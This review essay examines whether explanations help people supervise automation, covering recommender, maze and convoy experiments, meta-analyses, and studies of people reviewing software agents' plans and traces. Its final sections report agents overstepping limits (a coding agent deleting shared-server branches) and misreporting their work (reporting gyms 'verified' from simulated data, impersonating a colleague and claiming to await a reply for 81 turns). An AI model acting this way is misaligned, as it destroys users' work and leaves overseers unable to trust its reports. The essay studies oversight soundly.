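Margondai and Mouloua (2026) offer a theory in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* of why the same explanation can help in one case and harm in another. They propose that explanations make people question their own judgement ("The AI considered something I didn't"). This uses up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. When the load exceeds that capacity, people feel less in control and eventually stop engaging with the system.

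The theory treats the sense of control, A, as a quantity that drifts up or down over time with random fluctuations. The rate of drift, μ, depends on the amount of information, I:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

The constants μ₀, β and γ are all positive. With no explanation, the sense of control grows at the rate μ₀. Each addition of information lowers the rate, and later additions lower it by more. Starting from A₀, the average after time *t* is

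E[A] = A₀ exp(μ(I)*t*)

A person gives up when A falls to a boundary B, which is lower for people with more working memory. If σ is the size of the random fluctuations, the average time until this happens is

ln(A₀/B) / (σ²/2 − μ(I))

provided that μ(I) is less than σ²/2.

The table shows what the equations imply for one set of invented values. Time is in minutes, with μ₀ = 0.03, β = 0.02, γ = 0.01 and σ² = 0.02, and people give up when their sense of control has halved. The third column does not account for people who will already have given up.

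| Information level | Drift per minute | Average sense of control after 10 minutes | Average time until giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3% | 135% of the starting value | Three in four never give up |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 69 minutes |
| 2 | −5% | 61% | 12 minutes |
| 3 | −12% | 30% | 5 minutes |

In simulations by Margondai and Mouloua, adjusting the amount of information to the person's state worked better than always giving the most or the least. The best policy was to explain while the person's sense of control was high and little load had built up, and to withhold explanations once the person was depleted.

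Only part of the theory is based on data. It is well established that working memory is limited and that its capacity varies between people. The theory also draws on a 2021 study of physicians, in which performance was 55% with explanations of how a system worked as a whole, which took a lot of effort, and 81–87% with explanations of single decisions, which took little. But that study compared two kinds of explanation, so it is poor evidence that the amount of information was the problem. Margondai and Mouloua cite other experiments for the claims that too much transparency overwhelms people and that advice can work better when it comes after a person's own first judgement.

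The rest is modelling. The equations assume that information lowers the sense of control and that decisions get better and then worse as information increases. The simulations use the same assumptions, so they show what follows from the theory without testing whether it is true of people. Margondai and Mouloua list five predictions that experiments could test, including that people will give up sooner when explanations are more detailed and that those with more working memory will last longer.

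Some of the mathematics also fits people badly. With no explanations, the average sense of control grows exponentially for as long as the person keeps working, which cannot be right for an eight-hour watch. One of the theory's five predictions, that differences between people will keep increasing over time, conflicts with its own variance formula when the drift is strongly negative. At level 2 in the table, the differences grow for about 11 minutes and then shrink, because everyone's sense of control is heading towards zero.

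The broad idea is still useful, and the results from the Army pilots are consistent with it. The navigators' results are harder to reconcile with it, since transparency helped them understand the system's reasoning despite complex traffic. Perhaps complexity affects a supervisor differently from fatigue, because one puzzling encounter gives her a reason to read an explanation, while an hour of interruptions leaves her less able to.

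### Why the results differ

The main experiments differed in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them isolates a cause.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure of workload | Result with more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Reported workload | No increase, but slower comprehension |
| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 expert and 10 student controllers | Brain activity | Lower |
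| Skraaning and Jamieson, first two | Licensed nuclear crews | Ratings of task complexity | Lower |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, third | Licensed nuclear crews | Reported workload | No difference |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army pilots | Ratings, performance and bodily signals | Higher |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The navigators took longer with their display but didn't report more workload in questionnaires, so using only one of these measures would have changed the conclusion. Vogl and colleagues counted pilots' task performance as one sign of workload, so a display that distracted pilots could count as increasing workload even if they didn't feel busier. A company choosing a display for its control centre needs to know about both effort and time, because the display could tire operators, lengthen the queue, or both.

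Expertise explains less of the difference in workload than one might expect. Heatmaps reduced workload for both experts and students, and professionals took part in every experiment in the table, including those with opposite results. Expertise could still have some effect, because a novice may need an explanation more but have to work harder to understand it, while an expert may see the answer on the map and ignore the text. The preference for student volunteers in earlier research is still a problem because students have no routine that an extra display could disrupt, and they may not know which information a professional would have looked up anyway.

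The number of tasks seems to matter more. The pilots had four tasks at once, and the students watching drones had to follow several events. The navigators' task was to interpret the display, so reading it did not distract them from other work. But this is not a firm rule. People who supervised drones while searching for targets reported less workload when the drones explained what they could do.

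The most convincing account is that an explanation reduces workload when it replaces work the supervisor would otherwise have done. In the first two nuclear experiments, the display showed a device's activity beside the equipment, where an operator would look for it. In the third, crews had to watch another set of screens as well as the plant. The pilots had to read reasons for handovers, though they could have managed without these explanations.

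This account also implies that the same explanation can lower one supervisor's workload and raise another's. A ferry operator who always checks how the software has classified nearby vessels saves effort if the classifications appear beside the proposal. For an operator who usually approves without checking, reading the explanation is extra work. That increase is appropriate, because she is now doing part of her job that she had been skipping.

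The premise that explanations reduce the effort of understanding is therefore partly right. It holds best for a supervisor who has one difficult decision to make, wants to know the reason and has time to read it. It is least reliable for someone already handling several tasks, even though this is the person whose workload designers most want to reduce.

A fairer test would have people reach the same level of understanding with and without an explanation, then compare the time and effort they needed. Most of these experiments instead gave people more information and measured what they did with it. The navigators took longer with each display but also understood more, so they may have needed less time and effort for each thing they understood.

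## Whether explanations help supervisors catch errors

The third premise in the case for explanation is that a supervisor who understands a proposal better should also be better at telling whether it is right. The most direct tests put people in the ferry operator's position, where they accept or refuse actions proposed by a machine that is sometimes wrong. In the task researchers have used most, explanations lead people to accept more good proposals but rarely to refuse more bad ones.

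### Sensitivity and bias

Research on long watches distinguishes sensitivity from criterion, and the same distinction applies to judging proposals. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a supervisor tells right proposals from wrong ones. *Bias*, written c, measures her criterion, which is how inclined she is to accept proposals, whether right or wrong.

Both are calculated from two proportions. H is her hit rate, and O is the share of wrong proposals she accepts, or 1 minus her correct rejection rate. Then

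d′ = z(H) − z(O)

c = −½[z(H) + z(O)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong proposals equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means she leans towards accepting.

Suppose the ferry's software makes 100 proposals, of which 75 are right. Without explanations, the operator accepts 80% of the right ones and refuses 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 88% of the right ones and still refuses 60% of the wrong ones.

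| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted, out of 75 | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong proposals refused, out of 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 75 | 81 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.46 |

Her overall accuracy and sensitivity have both improved, but she still approves ten bad manoeuvres. Sensitivity depends on the gap between H and O, which widens when she accepts more good proposals, even if she accepts just as many bad ones.

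If her bias (c) had stayed at −0.29 while her sensitivity (d′) rose to 1.43, she would have accepted about 63 right proposals and refused about 17 wrong ones. Instead she became more willing to accept proposals, which raised her hits further but cancelled the gain in errors caught.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and three proposals in four are right, she will make the most correct decisions by leaning towards acceptance. With a d′ of 1.43, she could get at most about 82 decisions out of 100 right, while refusing only 12 of the 25 wrong proposals. But refusing a good turn delays a ferry by a few minutes, while approving one across a towline could kill people. The company should therefore care more about how many of the 25 wrong proposals she refuses than about her total number of correct decisions.

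### Choosing between two vehicles

Tests with people have produced almost exactly this pattern. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students were each asked to complete 200 simulated missions. On every mission, the student chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The weights of these factors varied between missions, and conditions such as rain along a vehicle's path could change its scores.

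A program called the Recommender proposed one of the two vehicles and was right on 75% of missions. The students knew that it was only "reasonably reliable". They had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle, and then learned whether they had been right.

For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, with bar charts of how it had calculated the scores. This fuller display contained evidence of any mistake. If the Recommender had left out the rain, for example, the chart had no rain symbol, and a student could discover this by comparing the chart with the map. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the missions on which the advice was right, so that students could not simply reject the advice whenever they found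 a mistake.

About half the students also saw how confident the Recommender was. The table gives the averages for the 64 who did not.

| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time taken for correct decisions | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 |

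Across all 131 students, the fuller display had a large positive effect on hits (F(1,129) = 65.28, p < .001, η² = .34). It also increased sensitivity (η² = .16) and made students lean further towards accepting (η² = .18; both p < .001), but it did not significantly change correct rejections (F < 1).

With the fuller display, these students accepted four or five more good proposals per 100 missions, but refused only about one more bad proposal per 400. They also decided faster and found the work slightly easier. These are real benefits, but with either display, students accepted about seven of every 25 wrong proposals. Someone who saw only the accuracy and workload figures would recommend the fuller display without knowing this. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the errors, because the students' correct decisions took less than half of the 25 seconds available.

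The confidence labels made no difference on average, although students used them. When the Recommender was "highly confident", students accepted more of its correct proposals than when it was "somewhat confident" (91% against 87%) and rejected fewer of its wrong ones (64% against 74%). The labels were accurate, since highly confident advice was right 90% of the time. But relying on them made students worse at catching the Recommender's few highly confident mistakes. The ferry's mistake about the barge could easily be a highly confident one.

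### Other experiments with the same task

Variants of the vehicle task go back about a decade. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, experiments by Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) both found that people used the advice more accurately when the display showed more information. Neither found that the extra information slowed people down or increased their workload. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), however, found that with more information people were more inclined to accept proposals, refused fewer wrong ones and became worse at telling right proposals from wrong ones.

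*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments, two of them new. On average, fuller displays raised hits and sensitivity, sped up decisions, lowered workload and increased trust. They also increased the bias towards accepting and did not significantly raise correct rejections. In one of the new experiments, with 73 students, hits rose from 88% to 92% but sensitivity did not improve. Correct rejections were lowest with the fuller display, though the difference was not significant.

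The pooled result is more reliable than any single experiment, but the experiments all came from one research group and used nearly identical tasks and mostly student volunteers. The pool also seems to leave out the result of Bhaskara and colleagues, since sensitivity rose in all four earlier studies it includes.

People may miss errors partly because they see a recommendation at all. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of recommendations and extra information separately. Each participant chose vehicles both with and without a recommendation, and different groups received no extra information, a medium amount or a lot. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

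Recommendations helped people make faster and more accurate decisions but made them worse at telling whether the information on the screen was accurate. People seem to have examined that information more carefully when they had to reach the decision themselves. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it, so removing the recommendations would not solve the problem.

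Fuller displays did help people catch errors in an earlier experiment that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe. Participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. The fuller displays led them to reject more wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. People may look for mistakes in an explanation mainly when they expect to find some.

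### Rerouting a convoy

Two experiments with a different task show that an explanation can reduce over-reliance, and that adding to the explanation can undo the benefit. Wright (2016) describes them in a doctoral dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while also looking for targets. Icons on a map marked possible events along the route, and a commander sent messages about activity in the area. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong. Wright measured complacency mainly by how often participants accepted the wrong recommendations.

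One group did not see RoboLeader's reasoning, a second saw it, and a third saw it with further information that made it ambiguous. In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but none about the proposed alternative. People who saw only the reasoning were less complacent than those who saw none, without taking longer or reporting more workload. People who also saw the ambiguous information were more complacent than those who saw only the reasoning, performed worse and were worse at judging when to trust the agent.

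In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing the reasoning had little effect on complacency, but the ambiguous addition again seemed to encourage it. Participants rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations than those in the first experiment, whether or not they saw its reasoning. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a US Army report on the same experiments, that information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from showing people the wrong amount of reasoning.

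These results are some of the best evidence that people can use reasons to catch errors. The reasons helped when people had no information of their own about the alternative route, but added little when they did. It is less clear why the longer version failed. The information it added was ambiguous, so the experiments cannot show whether a longer but clear explanation would have done the same harm. For example, a ferry operator might cope better with three clear facts about vessel B than with one that could mean either "towed" or "drifting".

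### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses that pool results from many tasks appear to contradict one another. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that Sargent and colleagues (2023) found a large benefit of transparency for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* describes an analysis of ten studies that did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. There may have been no benefit, or the studies may have been too few and too varied to reveal one.

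The third is also the most detailed. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analysed 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories, with or without help from AI. The studies measured performance as the share of correct decisions. Haag made two comparisons, with effects in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
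|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Only the second comparison separates the benefit of the explanation from that of the advice, and the effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a typical person with explanations does better than about 54% of the people who have only the advice, where 50% would mean no benefit.

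Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in studies with a low risk of bias from their design or reporting, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag also compared explanations that show which features influenced the answer, give similar examples, or describe what would have changed the answer, and found no significant difference between them.

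Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of studies. Haag left out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of help, a design the 2024 vehicle experiment also used. Sargent and colleagues drew on research about operators and automation and counted raw data and confidence ratings as forms of transparency.

The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Sargent and colleagues found that transparency made people depend more on the automation. Greater dependence alone can raise accuracy, as it does for an operator who approves everything. Suppose an explanation makes people accept an extra 5% of the right proposals and an extra 5% of the wrong ones. They then make 2.5 more correct decisions per 100 if the machine is right 75% of the time, and 4.5 more if it is right 95% of the time. Accuracy can therefore rise by a large amount even though people catch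 fewer errors.

A small average effect can also hide two larger effects in opposite directions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an online experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall. They improved decisions when the AI was right but made them worse when it was wrong, which is when a supervisor needs to catch the error.

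### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check a machine's answer, weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, the argument is that a supervisor checks a proposal when

*p* × L > C

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that the proposal is wrong, L is the loss if she accepts a wrong one, and C is the *verification cost*, the time and effort needed to check. This version assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only 70% of errors, the left side shrinks by 30%.

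Suppose a wrong proposal would give the ferry operator ten minutes (600 seconds) of extra work, and checking a proposal against the radar takes her 40 seconds. Checking is worthwhile if she thinks more than one proposal in 15 is wrong. The table shows how explanations could affect two operators, one who has come to trust the software and one who is new.

| Operator and display | Believed chance of error | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
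|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, no explanation | 5% | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | No |
| Experienced, explanation that speeds up checking | 5% | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | Yes |
| New, no explanation | 10% | 60 seconds | 40 seconds | Yes |
| New, explanation that only reassures her | 5% | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | No |

An explanation for the experienced operator might mark both vessels on the radar picture, so that she can compare their tracks at a glance. The new operator might read a fluent paragraph about collision rules that makes the software seem competent but is no easier to check than the proposal itself. One explanation can also both make a proposal easier to check and make the software seem more competent. If the marked radar picture reduced the experienced operator's estimate of the chance of error to 2%, her expected loss would be 12 seconds, and even a 15-second check would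 no longer seem worthwhile.

This account fits the vehicle experiments fairly well. The fuller display may have made mistakes easier to find, but it also raised students' trust in the Recommender from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale. When students could choose between the displays, they asked for the fuller one on only 41% of missions, and more often when the mission looked difficult. Participants who knew the advice was unreliable had a higher *p*, and they were the ones who used fuller displays to refuse more wrong advice.

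Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) directly measured how often people checked advice in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants in another version of the vehicle task could use a calculator to verify the advice, but each use cost them money. When more money depended on the decision, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, as the inequality predicts. They also reported more workload. With greater transparency, they checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

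People may have checked less because the display reassured them, or because it showed them what they needed and they didn't have to use the calculator. Loft and colleagues counted the reduction in checking as a benefit because people made decisions faster and no less accurately. For a supervisor whose job is to catch errors, checking less is a benefit only if the display replaces the checks she stops making.

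### Experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

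A small maze takes little effort to solve, so a highlighted path saves little. A large one takes a long time, but someone can follow a highlighted path through it fairly quickly. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore expected explanations to reduce over-reliance more in harder mazes. They varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward for a correct answer:

- **Difficulty.** Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighted paths made no clear difference in either. In hard mazes, 50 squares by 50, they reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.
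- **Ease of checking.** Some people received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They relied too much on the AI more often than people with highlighted paths, and about as often as people with no explanation.
- **Obvious errors.** In one version, the highlighting changed colour where the path crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

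The result for written directions is the most informative. The directions contained the same path as the highlighting, so both groups had the same reasons but differed in how much work it took to match them to the maze. The directions did not increase over-reliance either, which counts against the idea that people trust a machine more whenever it gives an explanation.

The reward's effect is hard to explain if over-reliance is only a reflex. It suggests that people were partly deciding how much effort to spend, but the experiments do not show that they calculated anything like *p* × L. A rough sense that the answer now mattered more would probably also have made them try harder for 50 cents.

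These tests favoured explanations in some ways, because a wrong answer always came with visible evidence of the mistake, and participants had practised with feedback and had nothing else to do. Each person in the hard condition saw only about three wrong suggestions, and very few participants tested the version with coloured highlighting. The results show that explanations can help people catch errors, but a ferry company could not use them to estimate how many errors its operators would catch.

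Another experiment gives weaker support to the idea that people check less when checking is hard. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people explored data with the help of AI suggestions. They used 57% of the suggestions in a hard task and 50% in an easy one. Of the suggestions they accepted, 2.97% were irrelevant in the hard task and 1.45% in the easy one. But the AI was also less accurate in the hard task, so people might have accepted more bad suggestions even if they checked just as carefully. The experiment varied task difficulty and did not test explanations.

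### Explanations that people can check

Many explanations do not make an AI's answers easier to check, and Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is why so many experiments find no benefit from explanations. A path through a maze can take a long time to find but is quick to check. A list of the factors behind a prediction doesn't make the prediction easy to check. For example, if an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists age and past arrests as its main reasons, a judge learns what influenced the prediction but still can't tell whether it is correct.

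Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | People and AI together did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, but advice without explanations achieved this too |

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. Knowing that an explanation had worked could have made them more likely to judge it verifiable. One of the five successes is the maze research itself, so the table is not independent support for that research. A stronger test would have people classify the explanations before anyone knew the results.

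*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that some explanations made it easier for people to work out what the AI had recommended, but did not lead them to rely on the AI more appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists example-based and feature-based explanations among the measures that had no effect on reliance. It also argues that researchers need to measure the value of a decision and the effort of getting it right, which few experiments do.

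An explanation can be easy to check and still not help a supervisor catch an error. The ferry operator can quickly confirm the distance to the nearest vessel on the radar, but that would not reveal the towline. The statement about vessel B is more useful, because if she checks it and finds it false, the turn may be wrong. Drawing the planned track across a live picture of the tug and the barge might be better still. She could then see that the ferry would pass between them, and perhaps see the towline too.

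The picture is not strictly an explanation, because it contains no account of the software's reasoning. The facts that would help her catch an error may differ from the software's reasons for its choice, especially when the error involves something the software did not take into account. Supervisors can use explanations to tell right actions from wrong ones, as the third premise states, but mainly when an explanation leads them to evidence they can check quickly.

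### Rare and serious errors

The inequality poorly predicts how people check for the errors that matter most. If an accident would be as bad for the operator as losing 1,000 hours of work, a 40-second check is worthwhile even if she believes that only one proposal in 50,000 is wrong. By this reasoning she should check nearly every manoeuvre that could cause a collision, but people who watch reliable machines often don't.

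One possible reason is that the operator has less to lose than the company, or that her losses seem remote after years without a problem. She may also believe that the software never makes this kind of mistake. Or her mind may have wandered, or approving may have become a habit, in which case she isn't making a choice at all. A bonus for accuracy might affect her choices, but it would probably do less to prevent a lapse of attention in the fifth hour of a watch.

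The experiments provide little evidence about the supervision of reliable systems. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of missions and the maze program on a fifth of mazes, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. If the ferry's software were right 99.9% of the time, and the operator knew it, her expected loss from an error that would make her lose ten minutes would be 0.6 seconds, which is less time than it takes to read a line of text.

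## Supervising software agents through plans, traces and approval prompts

In the vehicle and maze experiments, people judged one short proposal at a time. Someone supervising a software agent may have to judge an hour's work from a written record dozens of steps long. But she usually has more time than the ferry operator, and the agent states its reasons in plain language. Both seem like good conditions for explanations to work.

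### How an agent works and what its user sees

Such an agent is built around a language model, which can only produce text, and a surrounding program that lets it act. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model replies with text that names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out that action and sends the model a record of everything so far, including the result, and the model chooses the next action. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program stops it.

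*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times a year. The table shows what the user of such an agent sees.

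| What the user sees | When | In the aquarium task |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the work starts | Look up both prices, then compare the totals |
| Permission request | Before an action with lasting effects | Paying for the passes, if the user wanted them |
| Trace | During and after the work | Each page opened, the reason for opening it, and screenshots |
| Summary | At the end | The amount saved and how the agent worked it out |

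Coding agents offer similar views. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that reads the existing code and submits a plan before changing any files.

A permission request puts the user in the loop for one action. For the other steps, she is on the loop only if she is watching the agent. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran and come back to review the result.

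### How this differs from watching a vehicle

The agent's user has more time than the ferry operator, who has a moving picture and perhaps two minutes. She can search and reread the agent's text, and a wrong figure in a finished report does no harm until somebody uses it. But an agent saves no time if checking its work takes longer than doing the task.

Some actions do damage immediately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent issued a command to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own computer. With such commands, the user is in much the same position as the ferry operator.

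What counts as correct can also change while the agent works. Anyone would agree that a ferry running across a towline is a mistake, but one participant who had asked for *all* the tuna appetisers on a recipe site received five of the six and thought that was "probably good enough". Others added to a food order once they had seen the menu. Of the three people who noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days, one wanted a calculation based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekends only. A plan written beforehand could not have settled these questions, because the users did not yet know that they had a preference.

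This makes hits and correct rejections harder to count. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues judged each result against the participant's latest version of the request, and accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

### Errors missed with the standard trace

In that first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They asked the agent to answer the aquarium question, put a pizza in an online shopping cart and list the tuna appetisers. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 ended with a wrong result: one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the appetisers and ten of 12 for the aquarium.

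The errors were small. One person read in the trace that the cart held three items and believed it, although the browser showed two. In the appetiser task, the agent usually failed to scroll to the relevant part of a page, even though the heading was visible in the screenshot. In six of the aquarium runs, it could not find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer.

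These results don't show that the trace caused the misses, because they measure the person and the agent together and nobody did the tasks without a trace. Participants' comments suggest why the trace didn't prevent the misses. Nine of the 12 found the text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Many read mainly the final answer and looked further back only if something in it seemed unlikely. This saves effort but can miss errors such as a total based on an estimated ticket price, which looks as plausible as one based on a real price.

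### Three shorter versions

The second study tested three ways to condense the trace. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* version explained the answer in a short text and linked its claims to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

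Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, reviewed finished tasks and decided whether the answers were correct. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace stayed available to them.

| Design | Right judgements on wrong answers | Right judgements on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
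| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification, but they also took longest and went back to the full trace most often, so part of its advantage may have come from the extra reading. Each design also had its own three tasks, so an easier set of tasks could have produced the same pattern. The best and worst designs differed by six judgements out of the 23 made on wrong answers for each design.

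Participants' opinions were also mixed. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays but ranked it best for checking an answer because of its detail.

### How a reasonable process justified a wrong answer

When people in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote, adding that they might have done the same. People shown the flowchart, which emphasized the process most, did worst when the answer was wrong.

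The aquarium task shows how this happens. Looking up the prices of a pass and a ticket, multiplying by four and subtracting is the right method. The mistake was in one number, and a summary of the method leaves out where that number came from, so a user who approves the summary has checked only the method, which was never in doubt.

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because wrong runs usually look reasonable too. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of its correct runs and 80% of its wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise the user's estimate that the answer is right from 70% to only about 73%. Seeing an odd process should change the estimate much more, lowering it to about 37%. Participants did catch errors by noticing odd processes, for instance when the flowchart of one task had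 no step for checking a condition in the question.

Hiding the process would therefore be a mistake. People struggled when a design separated the facts from the order in which the agent found them, and one participant pointed out that an early error makes everything after it unreliable.

Some errors do not appear in the trace, because a list of the agent's actions leaves out the websites it never visited and the better source it failed to find. Participants wanted to know about these, and about information the agent had looked for without success. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

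### A faster interface with the same misses

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Selecting a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the tasks had wrong answers. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task. The counts in the first two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

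| Measure | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers refused, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Time taken to refuse a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations, though the 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider meaningful. The entire rise came from two correct answers that people had refused with the standard trace. As in most of the vehicle experiments, the better display did not help people refuse more of the wrong proposals.

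The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. A user would therefore no longer be able to rely on her own doubt to decide when to look again. This result is based on 11 missed errors in each condition, and the confidence interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations).

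The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers placed them by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also received a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere, so easy verification helps only if it covers the part that is wrong.

Because participants could use the web, many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy between the displays. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life. The agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since outperformed, so its mistakes may no longer be typical, though people's checking habits probably change more slowly.

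### Evidence that was already in the trace

A trace can help a supervisor find an error only if it contains some sign of one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems for such signs. In 68 of the runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, the agents either never mentioned this evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of nearby gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

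The errors also entered early, typically 18% of the way through a run, or around the ninth step of 50. Someone who reads only the last few steps will see an agent working consistently from a false belief. In an example from another collection, an agent had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner through the company chat. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, though each report looks sensible on its own.

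Approving a plan beforehand would not have revealed many of these errors. The largest group, 34 of the 95, began while an agent was carrying out a step, and another ten began when it interpreted a result.

No people supervised these runs, so the study shows that evidence was available but doesn't show whether a person would have found it. A language model annotated the runs, and no person checked its records. In 59% of the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mark. The sample contains only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain many apparent contradictions, such as two websites listing different prices, in which case a supervisor who investigated every one would waste a lot of time.

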